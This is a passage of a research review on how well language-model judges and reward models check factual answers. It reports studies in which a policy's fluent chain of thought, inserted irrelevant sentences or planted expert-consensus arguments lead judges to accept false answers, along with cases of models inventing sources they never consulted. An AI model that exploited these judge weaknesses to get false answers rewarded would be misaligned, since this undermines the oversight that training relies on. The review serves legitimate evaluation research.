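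The wrong answers came from the models themselves. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each answered every question 1,000 times. This makes the test hard in a way that is relevant to a judge, because the wrong answers are ones that a language model is likely to give. The researchers compared scores based only on the model's output probabilities with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. One output score was the probability of generating the answer, and another was the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

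Asking the model to verify the answer beat every other output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. So recognising a correct answer seems easier than producing one in these tests. The probe did better still, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores:

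| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

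Gemma usually answered the question with "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked to verify answers, it recognised "Volvo Buses" as correct but gave "BMW Group" an equally high score. A judge that accepted every answer scoring above 0.5 would accept both correct answers and two of the four false ones, much like the judges that accepted most of what they read. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the false ones, but all its scores are below 0.5, so the same threshold would reject every answer. Ranking the answers to one question is easier than deciding whether a single answer is good enough, and a reward model may have to do either.

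For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer by hand, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The model's usual single answer was right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only to 23.7%, but accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was added wherever it was missing. A judge could use such unexpressed knowledge if another model proposed the right answer.

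Probes can rely on features of their training data that have little to do with truth, which complicates this reading. In the comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues, one probe scored 99.9% with Llama on the template claims about cities it was designed for, but 56.3% on claims from long answers about obscure subjects. *Inside-Out* reduces the problem by comparing answers to the same question, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that a subject is obscure. However, it tested only small models and didn't let them think before answering or verifying. A chain of thought might have recovered some of the "hidden" knowledge, as it did with some of the lost keys in WikiProfile.

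A model's knowledge can also be read from its activations, without asking it to write anything. A scalar reward model computes its score directly from activations, so it is more like a probe than a judge that writes. If a model's activations separate true claims from false ones better than its written answers do, training a better readout may help as much as asking for more reasoning. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest using detectors like INTRA as rewards in training, but they didn't train a policy this way.

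## Persuasive reasoning in support of false claims

Many policies write a chain of thought before they answer, and a developer can show it to the judge along with the answer. A careful judge might find a mistake in it that reveals the answer was a guess. But a fluent chain can also lead a judge to accept a false answer it would otherwise have rejected. Similarly, the judge's own chain of thought can support a wrong verdict and leave the judge more confident in it.

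### Judges that read the policy's reasoning

Tu and colleagues took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions combine several facts), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. Up to ten models judged each set of answers twice, once from the answer alone and once with the answering model's chain of thought. The judges had no reference answer and wrote no reasoning of their own. The prompt told them to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. The researchers counted "uncertain" as a rejection, so some of the false rejections below may only reflect doubt.

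The table gives false acceptance and false rejection rates, calculated from the paper's figures for "overconfidence" and "conservativeness", which are shares of all answers. The answers come from Qwen3-8B, the policy, on Natural Questions, and 23.2% of them were correct. Each cell shows the percentage for the answer alone, then the percentage for the answer with the chain.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
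|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 86 | 16 → 4 | 58 → 33 | 67 → 55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 → 81 | 16 → 6 | 58 → 36 | 67 → 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 → 80 | 5 → 6 | 41 → 37 | 60 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 → 92 | 10 → 3 | 39 → 28 | 56 → 52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 → 74 | 6 → 6 | 54 → 41 | 68 → 60 |
| GLM-4-32B | 61 → 83 | 3 → 1 | 52 → 36 | 68 → 58 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19 → 57 | 25 → 15 | 79 → 53 | 78 → 64 |
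| GPT-4o | 30 → 29 | 11 → 17 | 74 → 74 | 79 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 → 23 | 9 → 25 | 63 → 76 | 73 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 8 | 9 → 44 | 76 → 84 | 81 → 74 |

Claude's false acceptance rates come from its accuracy and conservativeness, because its printed overconfidence figures repeat the row for Llama 3.1 8B.

The first seven judges all passed more false answers when they saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues class these judges as weak. Of all the answers Qwen3-8B judged, 34% were false ones that it rejected at first but passed after reading the reasoning.

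The size of this effect is uncertain. The paper also reports a run on a different sample of Natural Questions, with 36.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers correct. In that run, the chain raised the Qwen3-8B judge's false acceptance rate only from 42% to 49%, and it lowered Qwen3-32B's from 68% to 52%. The change of questions hardly seems enough to explain such a large difference between the runs.

With the chain, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge on GSM8K rose from 75% to 95%. But 94% of the answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done about as well. Qwen3-8B's false acceptance rate also rose, from 40% to 87%, though there were only 30 false answers. On a set of 140 MATH500 answers, half of them correct, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 80% to 56%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 53% to 64%. The judges had to reply with a single word, so they couldn't redo the working in writing.

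### How far strong judges use the chain as evidence

Tu and colleagues argue, against a pessimistic reading of their own results, that strong judges can use a chain of reasoning as evidence. This is reasonable, since a chain may go back and forth between two years, as in the Toyota example, or contain a mistake that the judge recognises, and either is a reason to doubt the answer.

Claude's verdicts give this some support. Claude passed 110 false answers and 105 correct ones when it saw only the answers, but 29 false and 65 correct when it also saw the reasoning chains. The number of false answers it passed fell by about three quarters and the number of correct ones by just over a third, so its extra rejections weren't random.

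However, Claude's rise in accuracy from 76% to 84% is due in large part to the test set, in which more than three quarters of the answers were false. Its balanced accuracy fell by almost seven points. The three strong judges were each tested on two factual sets with answers from three Qwen3 policies, which gives 18 comparisons. With a few misprints corrected using neighbouring columns, balanced accuracy rose in five of these, by less than three points each time, and fell in 13. On HotpotQA, with answers from Qwen3-8B, Claude's false rejection rate rose from 23% to 82%.

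The chains may simply have made these judges stricter. Each verdict was one word rather than a score, so the study can't show whether a higher threshold would have produced the same tradeoff when Claude saw only the answers. Claude's strictness also varied for no obvious reason. Without the chain, it passed 43% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions but only 14% of Qwen3-14B's, even though more of Qwen3-14B's answers were correct.

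The reply fails completely when DeepSeek-V3.1 is the policy. It answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions sample correctly.

| Judge of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 → 91 | 26 → 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 → 93 | 18 → 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 → 98 | 8 → 1 |
| GPT-4o | 17 → 87 | 6 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 → 94 | 22 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 → 63 | 8 → 22 |

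Adding DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning to the bare answers lowered GPT-4o's balanced accuracy from 88% to 55% and Claude's from 90% to 57%, where guessing would score 50%. Tu and colleagues suspect that the model's chains look well structured even when the answer is false, but they did not test this. With only one policy of this kind, it is also hard to tell whether its ability or some habit of its writing caused the drop. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who wants to reward a policy for its reasoning, because strong judges already accept some false answers when they see the reasoning.

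### A false premise followed by consistent steps

One question in the study is who the girl is in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The answer is Lisa Stelly, but Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel. Its chain of thought first places the song on the album *American Idiot*, then suggests that the girl may have been a fan who took part in the shoot. It gives her name, adds that she was the girlfriend of a friend of the band, and settles on that name.

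Tu and colleagues trace the failure to the wrong album, and they correctly place "21 Guns" on *21st Century Breakdown* (2009). The correct album would have been a useful lead, since Stelly plays Gloria, one of its two main characters. The error isn't random, because "21 Guns" also features in the stage musical *American Idiot*, and the band recorded a version with the cast. A judge that loosely associates the two titles may therefore accept the opening.

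From there, each sentence fits the one before it. A video needs performers, a fan could be one, and a fan might know someone close to the band. A judge that looks for contradictions will find none, because all the errors are in the premises, and the judge can spot them only if it knows the facts.

Nothing about *American Idiot* leads to Amanda Kessel, though, and correcting the album would leave her in place. The chain contains at least two separate false premises, and the second one leads to the wrong answer. Like the evidence models invent when they try to recall a fact, the details about the fan make the name look better supported without giving any reason to believe it.

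How much should fluency count? By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before × P(chain this fluent | answer correct) / P(chain this fluent | answer false)

If the policy writes equally fluent chains for correct and false answers, the last fraction is 1 and the chain should not change the judge's estimate. Suppose a judge acts as if the fraction were 5 (an invented figure). It then estimates a 60% chance that an answer is correct when the actual chance is 23%, and passes the answer. A model that has learned from textbooks and reference works can easily make this mistake, because clear explanations in those sources usually accompany correct answers.

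To see what judges respond to, the researchers inserted four sentences unrelated to the question into Qwen3-8B's chains. The sentences were about the Earth's orbit, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in the body, and the largest ocean and highest mountain. In one version all four were true. In others some or all were false, for example giving the Earth's orbit as 100 days. The table shows the percentage of answers that each of four judges passed. In this sample 44.8% of the answers were correct.

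| Judge | Answer alone | Original chain | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | False sentences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

When the reasoning chain began with four true but irrelevant sentences, GPT-4o passed so few answers that it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected at least 98%. Tu and colleagues conclude that fluency drives the verdicts. Another possible reason is that a sudden block of geography and anatomy suggests a malfunctioning policy, which a judge has some grounds to distrust. In either case, the chain's appearance overrode the strong judges' knowledge of the answer.

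Whether the added sentences were true mattered less than whether they were relevant. Adding the true sentences cut Qwen3-8B's pass rate by 30 points, and making them false cut it by another 13. GPT-4o's pass rate rose by 5 points when the sentences were made false. More false sentences did not reliably lead to more rejections, although the appendix appears to have swapped the texts for the two versions with the most errors. The study gives only pass rates for this test, so readers can't separate the two error rates.

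### Borrowed arguments in the judge's own reasoning

Tu and colleagues also had models grade their own answers immediately after writing them. Qwen3-8B marked 49% of its false answers correct, the same share as when it read the reasoning chain as an outside judge. The chain seems to have much the same effect whether or not the judge wrote it.

A judge with thinking could resist a bad argument by working through the question itself. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, using 17 models, some trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, and some not. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect option on questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, and between better and worse answers in human preference data. The researchers added an argument for the wrong option after the two options.

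The most harmful arguments were the shortest, such as a bare statement that most experts agree with option B. Reasoning models resisted false arguments better than the other models on the factual questions, but did worse on the preference data, at least against some kinds of argument. They were also more sensitive to trivial cues. When the researchers put "wait wait" or "Let me think" between the options, reasoning models kept the same verdict less often than the other models, by about 10 percentage points. Those cues always came just before the wrong option, so part of the effect could be a preference for whatever follows such a phrase.

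The reasoning models' chains suggest how false arguments influence their judgments. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B repeated inserted phrases about what experts believe, almost word for word, as if they were part of their own analysis. In one case, a cue reduced the expressions of doubt in the chain from four to one while the judge switched to the wrong option. These are individual cases, and the wider comparison is between models that differ in more than whether they think. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compared thinking and non-thinking judges, including Qwen3 in both modes, and found that thinking made them both more accurate and more robust. So a false argument can appear in a judge's reasoning as well as in its input, but thinking doesn't make judges gullible in general.

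### How a chain hides the signs of a guess

When a model guesses, it often assigns its answer a low probability or gives different answers on different attempts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) examined whether these signs remain when the model uses a chain of thought. The chain of thought came from the model answering the question, not from a separate judge.

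The first experiment used multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability a model gave each option. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so low entropy means the model strongly favours one option. ROC-AUC here measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Each table cell gives the figure without a reasoning chain, then with one. Entropy is in the paper's units.

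| Model and questions | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | ROC-AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 97.7 | 24.0 → 6.6 | 86.0 → 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 46.9 → 21.4 | 80.0 → 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 67.7 → 4.9 | 78.2 → 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 80.7 → 10.6 | 71.8 → 64.2 |

The models gave more correct answers and became much more certain, but their certainty said less about which answers were correct.

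Part of the drop in ROC-AUC may occur because the chain fixes the mistakes that the model was unsure about. The remaining mistakes would then be harder to detect on average, even if the chain doesn't make any individual mistake harder to detect. Llama 3.1 8B made only about 27 mistakes on the 1,172 ARC questions with a chain, compared with about 111 without one. But this can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues also plotted the wrong answers of the distilled DeepSeek model, which tended to have lower probabilities without a chain but had probabilities about as high as those of the answers overall with one.

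The main experiment covered every combination of four datasets (three of factual questions and one of news summaries), four models, three ways of prompting for a chain, two ways of deciding whether an answer was correct, and eight detectors, or 768 combinations in total. The detectors included the probability of the answer, the agreement between repeated answers, and the model's stated certainty. ROC-AUC fell in 440 combinations, or 57%. The published tables contain only 726 of the results, and the share would be 61% if calculated from that number.

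If chains made no difference, about half of the combinations should fall by chance, so the overall effect is modest. It also depends on how the researchers marked the answers. For the seven detectors other than stated certainty, ROC-AUC fell in 66% of cases when they compared each answer's wording with the reference answer, but in only 53% when they compared the meaning. By this count, ROC-AUC fell least often for a detector based on the model's attention, although Cheng and colleagues consider checks for agreement between answers the most robust.

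The clearest result is for stated certainty, the detector closest to a judge's verdict. It got worse in 42 of 54 published comparisons, including 34 of 36 for the two Llama models but only 8 of 18 for Mistral 7B. On PopQA, with answers graded by wording, a step-by-step prompt lowered the ROC-AUC of Llama 3.1 8B's stated certainty from 77% to 65%.

One question was about Walter Matthau's first film, *The Kentuckian*. After writing out its reasoning, a model answered incorrectly and referred to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", though it had consulted neither. Its stated certainty could rise from 0.2 to 1.0 with such reasoning. When the researchers sampled its answer repeatedly, the model still named the correct film in 3 of 15 attempts with one method and 1 of 20 with another.

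A generative reward model may have the same problem, because its score is the probability of "Yes" after a chain of thought. If the chain pushes that probability close to 0 or 1 whether or not the verdict is right, the policy is trained on a score that no longer shows which answers are doubtful. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, report that the probabilities of judges' verdicts can exceed 0.999 when the judges reply in a fixed format. For three Qwen3.5 judges, the probabilities tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones, with a ROC-AUC of 32–49%. Checking the written reasoning for signs such as whether its steps agreed with the verdict raised the ROC-AUC to 56–70%. These judges all reasoned before giving a verdict, so the results can't show how much of the false certainty comes from the reasoning.

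### Confidence in wrong verdicts

Tian, Han and colleagues found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that judges also overstate their confidence when they put it into words. Most experiments on whether thinking makes this worse test models on answering questions rather than on judging answers.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports the experiment closest to judging. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict how confident experts were in statements about the climate and about cancer hazards. It overstated their confidence in the climate statements by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On cancer hazards, the figure rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. A few hundred tokens of thinking therefore made the model much more accepting of the claims. However, the model was predicting the experts' confidence, not whether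 the statements were true.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines models' confidence on questions they got wrong at every level of reasoning. A perfectly calibrated model would have no confidence in these answers, so the calibration error is the average confidence a model states. From the lowest level of reasoning to the highest, this error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

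Longer thinking can also reduce confidence. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), models had to find several solutions to a problem. Models with short reasoning chains stayed confident even as the tasks got harder and they missed more solutions, while models with long chains became less confident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) could reconcile these results. It reports that calibration was worst with moderate reasoning, when a model had settled on an idea but not yet tested it. Long reasoning sometimes helped the model recover, except when its first idea was fundamentally wrong.

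That exception covers much of what a factual judge assesses. If the judge starts from a false birthplace and has no stored fact that contradicts it, longer reasoning has little chance of exposing the error. None of these four experiments measured how thinking changes a judge's stated confidence in its wrong verdicts on another model's factual answers. They make it likely that a short chain of reasoning increases that confidence, but they don't show by how much.

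### Reasons written to fit a verdict

A judge's rationale may have little to do with how it reached the verdict. Writing the rationale first doesn't rule this out, because the judge may lean towards a verdict from the start and write reasons to support it.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by changing the authorship labels on summaries, which should not affect how they are judged. Judges compared two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The texts stayed the same, but the judges saw no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or an uninformative badge. In a fifth version, they saw the swapped labels first, and then the researchers revealed the correct ones.

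The most telling cases are those in which a judge gave the same verdict with no labels and with swapped ones. The researchers measured how far the explanation had moved:

shift = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2

Here x and y are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the two explanations, and cos is the cosine of the angle between x and y, so identical explanations have a shift of 0. They also checked whether the wording had moved towards what the label would suggest, and found substantial effects. In this way a label can shape a judge's reasons, leading it to praise different qualities in the same text. The move towards the label is better evidence of this influence than the shift alone, because some shift would occur anyway if the judge samples its words at random.

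Tapwal and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring judges to write notes quoting the document before scoring, and then locking the notes. An ungrounded judge has no document to quote. It could write down what it remembers before it sees the policy's answer, which would keep the answer from influencing its notes, but the notes could still be false.

Developers can also train judges to give better reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes judges that reach the right verdict through faulty logic, and proposes a reward that multiplies two scores. The first is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if not. The second compares the judge's list of reasons with human reasons, and is higher when the matching ones come first. A right verdict with no matching reasons therefore earns nothing. If the judge gives three reasons, and the first and third match the two that people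 gave, the second score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If the second and third match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.58.

This approach needs human reasons for every training example. *Judging the Justification* (2026) removes that need by assessing whether a rationale is valid and whether it supports the verdict, then training the judge to prefer the better of two rationales that reach the same correct verdict. For factual claims, checking support is much easier than checking validity. A rationale that gives 1958 as the year Toyota arrived in America fully supports the verdict that the answer "1958" is correct, and only someone who knows or looks up the year can tell that the rationale is wrong.

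## What reward model benchmarks show about reasoning and factuality

Benchmarks for reward models test judging directly by showing the judge several answers to a question and checking whether it prefers the one marked as correct. *RewardBench 2* has a section on factual errors, but the way the test was built and labelled casts doubt on the apparent finding from its scores that reasoning helps with mathematics but not with facts. Experiments that switch thinking on and off in the same judge are better evidence, though few of them test facts.

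### The factuality part of RewardBench 2

The factuality part has 475 prompts that real people wrote to a chatbot. Each comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. One person asked how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One of the wrong answers describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, and another has each team play at least four innings in a Test match. The errors are often deep in otherwise sound answers.

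The table shows some of the scores that Malik and colleagues published, as percentages.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | language model as judge | 87.2 | 72.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | language model as judge | 82.7 | 74.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | scalar | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language model as judge | 75.5 | 89.8 |
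| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | language model as judge | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | language model as judge | 67.4 | 85.2 |

The Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, which writes no reasoning, scores 9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on factuality and 12 points lower on mathematics. This may be because reasoning lets Gemini check a calculation but gives it no information to check a fact against.

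But the two models differ in almost every other way. Skywork's developers trained their model to score answers, while Gemini is a general model that was prompted to judge them. The researchers tried two prompts, one asking for the best of the four answers and one asking for a rating of each from 1 to 10, and reported results from whichever worked better. Models asked for ratings often gave several answers the same rating, which earns only part of a point. Claude Opus 4 also breaks the pattern, since it is a prompted language model but does better on factuality than on mathematics.

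The most puzzling result is that the smaller Skywork model, with 3 billion parameters, scores slightly higher on factuality than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger models store far more facts, so the Skywork model can hardly store more than Gemini. The score must depend heavily on something other than stored facts.

A reward model's factuality score may depend on its training data. Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models from five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two collections of preferences. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o chose the better answer, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. The Tulu data gave the higher factuality score every time, by 8.5 to 12.9 points, while neither collection was consistently better for mathematics. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters with the same data added only 5 to 7.5 points.

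GPT-4o also labelled the factuality test, so a reward model that has learned GPT-4o's preferences may score well partly because it matches the labeller. This isn't proven, because the Tulu collection is also larger and may teach more attention to accuracy. Later work confirms that training can change these scores a lot even when the underlying model stays the same. *VERA* (2026) describes a training method that raised Qwen3 judges' factuality scores above those from two standard methods, but the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the safety part fell from 81% to 50%.

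### How two language models set the labels

Nine models, including GPT-4o, wrote the answers, sometimes normally and sometimes with instructions to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. The researchers put the answers in groups of four, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate answer in each group, and dropped the roughly 30% of groups where its choice differed from GPT-4o's label. They spot-checked the results but don't describe checking every label against a source.

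This procedure removes many of the facts that language models haven't learned. If Claude couldn't tell which of four answers was accurate and picked at random, it would agree with the label a quarter of the time, so three quarters of such groups would be removed. If GPT-4o was also guessing, chance determines whether the label on a surviving group is correct. If both models make the same factual error, the group stays in the test with the wrong label, and a judge that picks the accurate answer is marked wrong.

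The procedure could therefore hide how much thinking helps a judge recall facts. If thinking lets a newer judge recall an obscure fact that both labelling models had wrong, the judge's score would go down. And if most of the surviving facts are ones that strong models recall easily, thinking can't improve recall much.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores only 73.3% on the finished test, even though it picked the labelled answer in every group that survived filtering. A loss of knowledge can't explain the drop. The filtering prompt asked for the most accurate answer, while the test asks for the best answer or a rating, and a judge may also give different verdicts on different runs. A gap of several points between two judges could therefore reflect how they weigh accuracy against other qualities, rather than what they know.

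Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural, but using only natural errors would have left too few prompts, so Malik and colleagues mixed 213 natural cases with 269 planted ones (slightly more in total than the final 475). A model that plants an error starts from something it takes to be true and changes it, sometimes into something odd, such as the bat-smacking bonus. A policy's own inventions usually look more plausible to a judge with similar training, so the average score probably overstates how well a judge would catch them.

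The researchers also found that groups in which a single model wrote all four answers were about as difficult as groups with answers from different models. This rules out the worry that a judge could succeed by recognising the better writer, which might work if accurate answers came mostly from strong models and false ones from weak models.

In another experiment, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers on several other tests. The benchmark's factuality score predicted the results better than any other part of the benchmark did. The overall benchmark score predicted results on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, less well than it predicted results on the other tests. This is consistent with the benchmark having lost many of its obscure facts, but results on PopQA also had less in common with results on the other tests.

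*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reviewed the labels of five parts of RewardBench 2, including factuality, and flagged doubtful items in all of them. The safety part had the fewest, six out of 450.

### The same judge with and without thinking

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three small Qwen3 models with and without thinking. Comparing each model with itself removes differences in size and training data. The test used the first RewardBench, where the model chooses the better of two answers. Each cell shows the percentage of correct choices without thinking, then with it.

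| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

The largest model gained 10.5 points on average. Repeated judging can't explain this gain, because combining three verdicts without thinking raised the model's reasoning score by less than one point. However, the study provides no direct evidence about facts, because the first RewardBench has no factuality category. Its "reasoning" category consists of mathematics and code, and its hard chat category consists of comparisons between answers that differ subtly.

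In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues include factual material from the factuality part of RewardBench 2, reduced to pairs, and the knowledge part of JudgeBench. Overall accuracy rose with thinking from 70.0% to 78.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. The two larger models used about six times as many tokens when thinking. The paper plots the gains by subject without giving the numbers. They were large in mathematics and coding, and small or negative on knowledge.

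Zhang and colleagues add that the two modes usually agree on factual recall. They base this on reading individual cases, not on a count. If it holds generally, it limits how much thinking can help, because

gain = b − c

where b is the share of items that the judge gets right only with thinking, and c is the share it gets right only without. If the modes agree on 95% of the items, the gain can't be more than 5 points. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* gives these shares for Qwen3 4B. In the reasoning category, b is 16.6% and c is 1.7%. In ordinary chat they are 2.7% and 1.8%, so thinking changes few results there and some of the changes are for the worse.

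The two studies are consistent. Both find large gains where the judge can redo the work and little change on safety. The ten-point gain in the first study comes almost entirely from categories where the second study's results also predict improvement. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found a similar pattern for judges of answers about images. Thinking helped more with checkable reasoning than with open-ended answers, and it helped small models more than large ones.

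*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest numbers on knowledge. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law, 306 of which test knowledge, such as whether a statute is recited correctly or which law applies. People with legal training wrote the marking criteria from reference answers, and an annotator checked every pair. The table shows accuracy on the knowledge pairs for judges that received no reference answer.

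| Judge | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.7% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.3% | 71.9% |

Thinking improved all five judges' scores, but each by less than two points. The smaller judges still had plenty of room to improve, since Qwen3-14B reached 90.7% when given a reference answer. A scalar model that Skywork built on Qwen3-8B scored 77.1%, within two points of Qwen3-8B's own verdicts with and without thinking. On these questions, the choice of model affected scores far more than whether the model wrote anything.

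The scalar models also lose the advantage they had on RewardBench 2. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.3% on legal knowledge, while GPT-5.5 scored 93.0%. Part of this gap must come from the language and the subject, because a Llama model trained mostly on English has probably seen little Chinese law. Still, this ranking is what one would expect from a test that depends on stored facts.

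These labels also have weaknesses. In a blind recheck of a small sample, two annotators agreed on only 76% of the knowledge pairs. The answers also include an analysis before the conclusion, so even judges that wrote no reasoning themselves read the policy's reasoning.

### Exam questions in JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one false. The knowledge part has 154 pairs based on university-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice set that Lin and colleagues also used. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

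This method also selects mostly questions where GPT-4o recalls a fact unreliably or occasionally makes a mistake in working something out. If GPT-4o reliably recalls a fact, all its answers are right and the method drops the question. If it never learned the fact, most of its answers are wrong, and the method keeps the question only if a guess happens to be right.

The knowledge part covers both recall and derivation. It includes the question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, which depends mainly on recall and which Qwen3 got wrong only with thinking enabled. Many other questions require calculation, so a gain on this part could come from better arithmetic.

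Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge at three levels of reasoning effort. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Part | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0 | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 69.4 | 86.7 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 83.9 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Coding | 83.3 | 92.9 | 100.0 |

When its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the judge gained 20 points on reasoning problems such as logic puzzles but only 4.5 points, or seven pairs, on knowledge questions. The mathematics score rose just as little, perhaps because it was already high at low effort. These figures compare more reasoning with less, not with none, so they would miss any benefit of brief reasoning.

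A comparison of two prompts for GPT-4o includes a condition closer to no reasoning at all. One prompt called for only the preferred answer. The other instructed the model to write its own answer first, analyse both candidates and then decide. Accuracy rose from 44.2% to 50.6% on the knowledge part, a gain of ten pairs, and from 66.1% to 75.0% in mathematics. Writing before deciding therefore helped on knowledge questions too, and by more than in *LegalRewardBench*, but the reason is unclear because the exam questions mix recall and derivation.

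A strict marking rule lowers these scores. Each judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guesses at random and never declares a tie is right in both orders 25% of the time. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter and random scoring is right 50% of the time. Tan and colleagues report 63.0% on knowledge for GRM-Gemma-2B, a scalar model with 2 billion parameters. That matches o3-mini at low effort, but it is a smaller improvement over chance.

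### What a fair test would need

None of these benchmarks groups its questions by which facts the judge has stored, so a small average gain from reasoning could be explained in two ways. Reasoning might help the judge recall many facts it has trouble retrieving while making its verdicts on others worse, or it might have almost no effect.

A better experiment would start with false answers that a policy gave without being told to make errors. Researchers would write a correct version of each, changing only the disputed name or date. People would check both versions against a source and record which source they used. They would also mark the claims that a judge could settle by inference, so that gains from inference aren't mistaken for gains in recall.

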